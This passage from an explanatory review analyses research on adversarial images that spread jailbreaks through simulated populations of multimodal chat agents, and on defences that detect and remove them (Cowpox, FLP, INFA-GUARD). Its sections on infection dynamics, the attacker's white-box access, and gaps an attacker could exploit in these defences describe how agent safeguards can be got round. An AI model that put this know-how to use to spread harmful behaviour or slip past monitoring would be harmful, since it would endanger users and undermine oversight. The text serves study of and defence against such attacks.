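| 31 | Over 99.9% | 23% | About 100% (caption's range ends) |

The measured share at round 22 is within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the prediction for 1,024 seeds. A single seed could not plausibly have produced that share, because even with a perfect image, one carrier would lead to only about 7,500 carriers on average after 22 rounds.

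At a factor of 1.5 per round, growing from 1 carrier to 1,024 takes about 17 rounds, though luck in the earliest pairings could change that by a round or two. A run starting with one carrier would therefore reach 96 per cent at about round 39 instead of round 22. Starting with 1,024 carriers saved a lot of computing time, since 32 rounds with a million agents took eight high-end graphics processors nearly a month.

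The correction changes the timing but not the logarithmic growth. The researchers started from a single carrier in populations of 256 and 1,024, and the image spread through both. In a population of a million, spread should be no harder during the missing early stage, because the first carriers would rarely meet one another. Wu and colleagues also varied the number of initial carriers from 1 to 16 in a system that included defended agents. They found that extra carriers shifted the curve earlier but barely changed its shape or peak.

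However, the large runs do not test how time depends on population size. Gu and colleagues ran 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 agents with 16, 128 and 1,024 seeds, so the starting share was always the same and the rule predicts the same curve for all three. The results at round 22 were close, at 95.03, 96.02 and 96.23 per cent. The evidence that time grows logarithmically with population size, up to a million agents, is the mathematics and the smaller runs that matched it. A million-agent run with a single seed would also need the image to keep working through 17 more rounds of conversation, which the failures with small budgets show isn't guaranteed.

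### Assumptions that favour spread

When every agent in *Agent Smith* runs the same VLM and CLIP encoders, an attacker with white-box access to one agent has the weights of all of them. Wu et al. and Ma et al. describe the attacker as having such access to just one agent, for instance by hosting it. Wu et al. acknowledge that sharing one model makes the population more vulnerable. Image jailbreaks rarely transferred between models in Schaeffer et al.'s tests, so an attacker who guessed the wrong model would probably fail.

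The attacker also needs a sample of the agents' conversation records. Using fewer than the usual 512 records generally lowered the infection ratio at round 16, although even small samples sometimes produced substantial spread.

The simulation assumes that every chat includes a picture and that every answerer stores it. The second assumption matters more, because if agents did not store the pictures they received, β would be zero and the image would not spread. If only half the chats included a picture, the image would spread more slowly, but albums would also turn over more slowly, so β and γ would fall together and the threshold would not change. In the best case for the attacker, spread would then take about 1.8 times as long. The simulation also assumes that answerers never pass images back to askers, which works against the attacker.

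Random mixing may be the least realistic assumption. It pairs each infected agent with an uninfected one in almost every early round. If the agents formed a ring and chatted only with their neighbours, the infected stretch could grow by at most two agents per round, and the time to infect everyone would be proportional to the population instead of its logarithm.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured how contact patterns affect a different kind of spread. They simulated up to 100,000 agents, using behaviour extracted from four language models. The agents met in pairs and tried to agree on one of two words. When each agent had only four fixed contacts, agreement took up to 12 times as long as under random mixing. Yet for most of the models, an established choice was easier to overturn on a network than under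 random mixing. In the most uneven network, the median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn it was 3 per cent if they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they had the fewest contacts.

These percentages do not apply to images, because an agent changes its word after repeated encounters, whereas one chat is enough to pass on an image. Still, the comparison suggests that random mixing is not always the worst case. A sparse network would probably slow an infectious image, but an attacker who could plant it in a heavily connected agent might offset much of the delay.

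## Tests of defences and later use of the work

Most of the experiments described so far attacked undefended systems. AttackVLM and Agent Smith each include a small test of how well adversarial images work after being altered, and later teams have built defences specifically to stop such images from spreading among agents.

### Disturbing the image

The AttackVLM researchers added random noise to finished adversarial images. In one example, the attack made the model describe a painting of sunflowers as a red and black bird on a branch. With some noise, the model described the bird on top of a sunflower, and with more it described only the sunflowers. The researchers call their images reasonably insensitive to noise. But the noise that changed the branch to a sunflower had a standard deviation of 0.025, or about 6 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is no larger than the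 attack's own changes. The researchers give examples but no success rate, and they had not designed the images to withstand noise.

Gu and colleagues tested an attacker who builds the adversarial image knowing that pictures will be randomly flipped, resized and JPEG-compressed. To get a high infection rate under these conditions, they allowed larger alterations than usual, either a 16-pixel border or changes of up to 32 steps per pixel value. This suggests that images with the usual limit of 8 did worse. The more heavily altered image reached about 90 per cent of agents, after which the share behaving harmfully fluctuated.

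Partial protection may not stop an outbreak in a population of agents. In the researchers' model, an outbreak dies out only if the spread rate is at most twice the recovery rate. An image stays in an album of ten for about 20 rounds, so a defence that only blocked transfers would have to block about nine in ten of them.

Gu and colleagues named purification (using an image generator to remove adversarial changes) and adversarial training as possible defences, but tested neither and expected attackers to adapt. For adversarial training, they cite work that tunes a protective text prompt. Such a prompt might stop agents from producing the harmful text, but CLIP would still select the image from the album and the agents would still pass it on.

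### Cowpox

Cowpox is named after the mild disease whose virus protects people against smallpox. Wu and colleagues designed it for a defender who controls only a few agents, because nobody could modify every agent in a network spread over phones and vehicles.

A guarded agent chats like any other, but after an exchange it asks a language model whether the answer looks harmful, varying the wording so that an attacker can't easily prepare for it. If so, the agent makes a replacement for the image that led to the answer, which the researchers call a cure. It starts from either the attacker's image or a harmless one and alters the pixels until agents with harmful text in their chat history will retrieve the cure rather than the attacker's image. It then replaces the attacker's image in its album with the cure.

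From then on, the cure spreads in the same way as the attack. An infected agent that receives the cure holds both pictures, but the next time it asks a question, it picks the cure and passes that on instead. Uninfected agents also receive the cure, which protects them until it drops out of their albums.

When the guarded agent made a cure from the attacker's image, raising the image's retrieval score usually removed the harmful effect too. In a test on 200 images, the agents' answers about the cures closely matched their answers about the original pictures, with BLEU scores of 0.82 to 0.87. For the attacker's images, the score was about 0.01 or lower. This fits the partial failures in Agent Smith, where agents kept retrieving the image after it had stopped producing the exact harmful text.

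The population recovers if the cure converts infected agents faster than the attacker's image converts cured agents back. Wu and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which agents never lose a picture and the cure spreads equally well to infected and uninfected agents. In one place they state the condition as "at least as fast", but under their equations both pictures stay in circulation when the rates are equal, so the cure has to be strictly faster.

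Cowpox also can't start until a guarded agent has received the attacker's image and recognised it. The tests used four guarded agents among 128. If the image reached the agents in random order, the first guarded agent would be about the 26th to receive it, and by then a fifth of the population would be carrying it. The ranges below cover both ways of making the cure.

| Attacker's image | Peak share behaving harmfully, no defence (%) | Peak with Cowpox (%) | Harmful at least once by round 32, with Cowpox (%) | Harmful in round 50, with Cowpox (%) |
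|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel border | 99 | 73–74 | 90–91 | 3 |
| 8-pixel border | 99 | 76–78 | 91–92 | 0–2 |
| Pixel changes up to 8 | 99 | 55 | 84 | 1–3 |
| Pixel changes up to 16 | 100 | 69–71 | 90–91 | 2–3 |

Without a defence, 94 to 99 per cent of agents were still behaving harmfully in round 50. Cowpox ended the outbreak, but only after most agents had behaved harmfully at least once. With 16 guarded agents instead of 4, the peak fell to about 40 per cent. When the researchers enlarged the population to as many as 512 agents and kept only four guards, the peak came later and was higher. (One of the defended runs has a current ratio above its cumulative ratio at round 16, the same impossible result as in two of the undefended runs, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.)

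The model that inspects the answers classified only 84.7 per cent of single answers correctly. Wu and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.8 per cent and a false negative rate of 12.5 per cent, but these add up with the accuracy to 100, so the two rates must be shares of all the answers tested, and the true error rates are higher. If half the test answers were harmful, for instance, the model missed a quarter of them. The researchers argue that misses matter little because guarded agents usually encounter the attacker's image several times, and the recovery in their simulations supports this.

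Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and had a copy of the cure. This attacker released an improved image in round 65 and caused a second, smaller outbreak. They argue that the defender has the easier task, since a cure only has to be retrieved, while the attacker's image must be retrieved and also produce the harmful text. That may favour the defender in the long run, but each new image can do damage before a cure takes effect. The test did not include an attacker who tries to fool the inspecting model.

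### Foresight-Guided Local Purification

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that guarded agents tend to settle on one or two cures, which may make conversations monotonous. Ma and colleagues make this their main objection. They argue that Cowpox replaces one image that every agent retrieves with another, and leaves the attacker's image in the album.

They measured the variety of retrieved pictures by entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of retrievals that went to picture i. Entropy is zero if every agent retrieves the same picture and rises as retrievals spread over more pictures. With Cowpox, entropy added up over 64 rounds was 41 to 60 per cent of its level in an unattacked population, compared with 27 to 29 per cent with no defence. This total includes the variety lost while the attacker's image was still spreading, so the cure isn't responsible for the whole shortfall.

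The same experiments give less support to the claim that Cowpox makes the agents' conversations uniform. Ma and colleagues measured how widely the chats differed in meaning. Under Cowpox, this spread averaged between 0.47 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 in the unattacked population. The average content of the chats did shift, so the agents talked about different things than usual, but with roughly the same variety.

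Their own defence, Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), runs inside each agent and circulates no new pictures. Before a real chat, the agent simulates chats between invented characters with different names and personalities, who choose pictures from its album. If the agent is healthy, the characters should choose different pictures and say different things. If the album contains the attacker's image, they tend to choose it every time and produce similar text. FLP classes the agent as infected only if the variety of both the pictures and the text falls below thresholds taken from unattacked populations.

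The agent then looks for the image by comparing its simulated chats with those from the previous round. A sudden change in meaning suggests that the image has just arrived, so the agent deletes its newest picture and newest chat record. If the chats lack variety but haven't changed much, the image has probably been there for some time. In that case the agent splits the album in half, repeats the test on each half, and keeps splitting any half that looks infected. When a suspect group has three pictures or fewer, the agent deletes the whole group. For an album of ten with one bad image, this also deletes one or two harmless pictures.

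Ma and colleagues report that FLP cut the highest cumulative infection ratio from over 95 per cent to at most 5.47 per cent, which is seven of the 128 agents. The simulation began with four carriers. In most settings no agent behaved harmfully, because FLP removed every copy of the image before the first chat.

That near-perfect result depends on the first carriers running the defence. An attacker who hosts an agent, as Wu and colleagues envisage, could leave FLP out and keep passing the image on. The other agents would then have to catch each new copy. The comparison with Cowpox is also uneven, because every agent runs FLP, while Cowpox is meant for populations in which only a few agents are protected.

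FLP gives a false alarm on 5.7 to 7.1 per cent of healthy agents. In the detection tests, 85 to 88 per cent of alarms were correct, but infection was common in those tests. (Ma and colleagues write that 70 per cent of the 800 agents were infected, but their precision and accuracy figures fit only if 30 per cent were.) If one agent in a thousand were infected, a 6 per cent false alarm rate would mean about 60 false alarms for each infected agent. In a separate test of the removal step, FLP deleted 97.7 per cent of the attacker's images and kept 80.6 per cent of the harmless ones.

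Losing harmless pictures did not reduce variety when the agents ran LLaVA-1.5. With InternVL2, however, cumulative entropy under FLP fell to 54 per cent of the normal level by round 64. That was still far higher than the 18 per cent under Cowpox, but it weakens the claim that FLP preserves variety on every model. The infection figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical throughout, both with no defence and with Cowpox, which looks like a copying error.

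The defence takes a lot of computation. Ma and colleagues report that it takes twice as long as a version with a single character, which is itself slower than no defence. With the default four characters, each agent simulates at least two chats per round. Each pair of agents holds only one real chat per round, so there are at least four simulated chats for every real one. They suggest running the simulations while agents are idle.

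They did not test FLP against an attacker who knows how it works. They argue that such an attacker faces a conflict, because an infectious image has to produce the same behaviour everywhere, which is what FLP checks for. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because an agent counts as infected only if both measures are low, so an attacker would need to keep only one above its threshold.

### Beyond random pairs of agents

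Both defences were developed for Agent Smith's simulation, in which agents chat in random pairs, save every picture they receive and have no task to complete. When Wu and colleagues tested a mixed population with two VLMs and two retrieval encoders, the attack was less effective and Cowpox worked almost as well as before. They acknowledge that the defence would need to be modified for systems with other procedures.

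FLP could have particular trouble with shared tasks. Agents working together on one document or screenshot have good reason to keep retrieving the same picture and discussing the same subject, and FLP might mistake this repetition for infection. Cowpox may depend more on which agents communicate with each other. In a sparse network, an outbreak could grow for a long time before it reached a guarded agent, and the cure would then have to spread through the same few connections.

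Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, studied defence in networks where agents have fixed contacts, though the attacks used text instead of images. They trained a detector to distinguish attackers from agents that the attackers had misled. The detector uses the connections between agents, since a misled agent is likely to have an attacker or another misled agent among its neighbours. The defence replaces attackers with copies of a healthy agent and edits the replies of misled ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the success rate of attacks on agents' memories from 38.3 to 6.1 per cent after three rounds of communication. Dealing only with the attackers worked less well, because the agents they had already misled kept spreading the harmful content.

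More realistic agents usually divide up work rather than chat as equals. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 13 arrangements of agents that operated browsers and desktops or wrote code. They cite Agent Smith, but measured how often a malicious user could get a harmful task done, not whether harm spread between agents. On browser tasks, the rate was 10 per cent for a single GPT-4o agent, 38 per cent when a coordinator split the work between two specialists, and 3 per cent when a coordinator supervised one agent step by step. The specialists saw only fragments of the task, which looked harmless on their own. No arrangement was safest in every setting, so results from one simulated chat format are a poor guide to how other multi-agent systems behave.

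### How later papers describe the result

Researchers often cite Agent Smith to show that one compromised agent can endanger many. Hagag and colleagues cite it for this general point, which its simulations support. Wu and colleagues write that the attack can compromise "millions of agents" in a few rounds of communication, but the largest simulation had about one million.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and sorted attacks by the part of an agent system they target. The survey credits "Niu et al." with showing that an image planted in one agent could jailbreak more than a million others. The description matches Agent Smith, which has no author called Niu. Both the survey's description and Gu and colleagues' abstract for Agent Smith omit that 1,024 agents carried the image at the start.

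Chu also lists the attacker's knowledge as black-box, although Gu and colleagues built their image with full access to the agents' models. This error matters more for judging the danger than the number of starting carriers does, because it implies that an outsider could launch the attack without knowing which models the agents run. The survey's introduction cites the same "Niu et al." reference for one of three "production incidents", but Agent Smith's million agents existed only in a simulation.

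According to the survey, verifying the identity of every sender would not stop this kind of attack from spreading, because a compromised agent passes on the harmful content through its normal, authorised channel. Chu also cites a large study by Khodayari and colleagues, which found that attackers commonly plant instructions in content that live AI systems read. That finding shows a real route into an agent, but it does not show an image spreading between agents.
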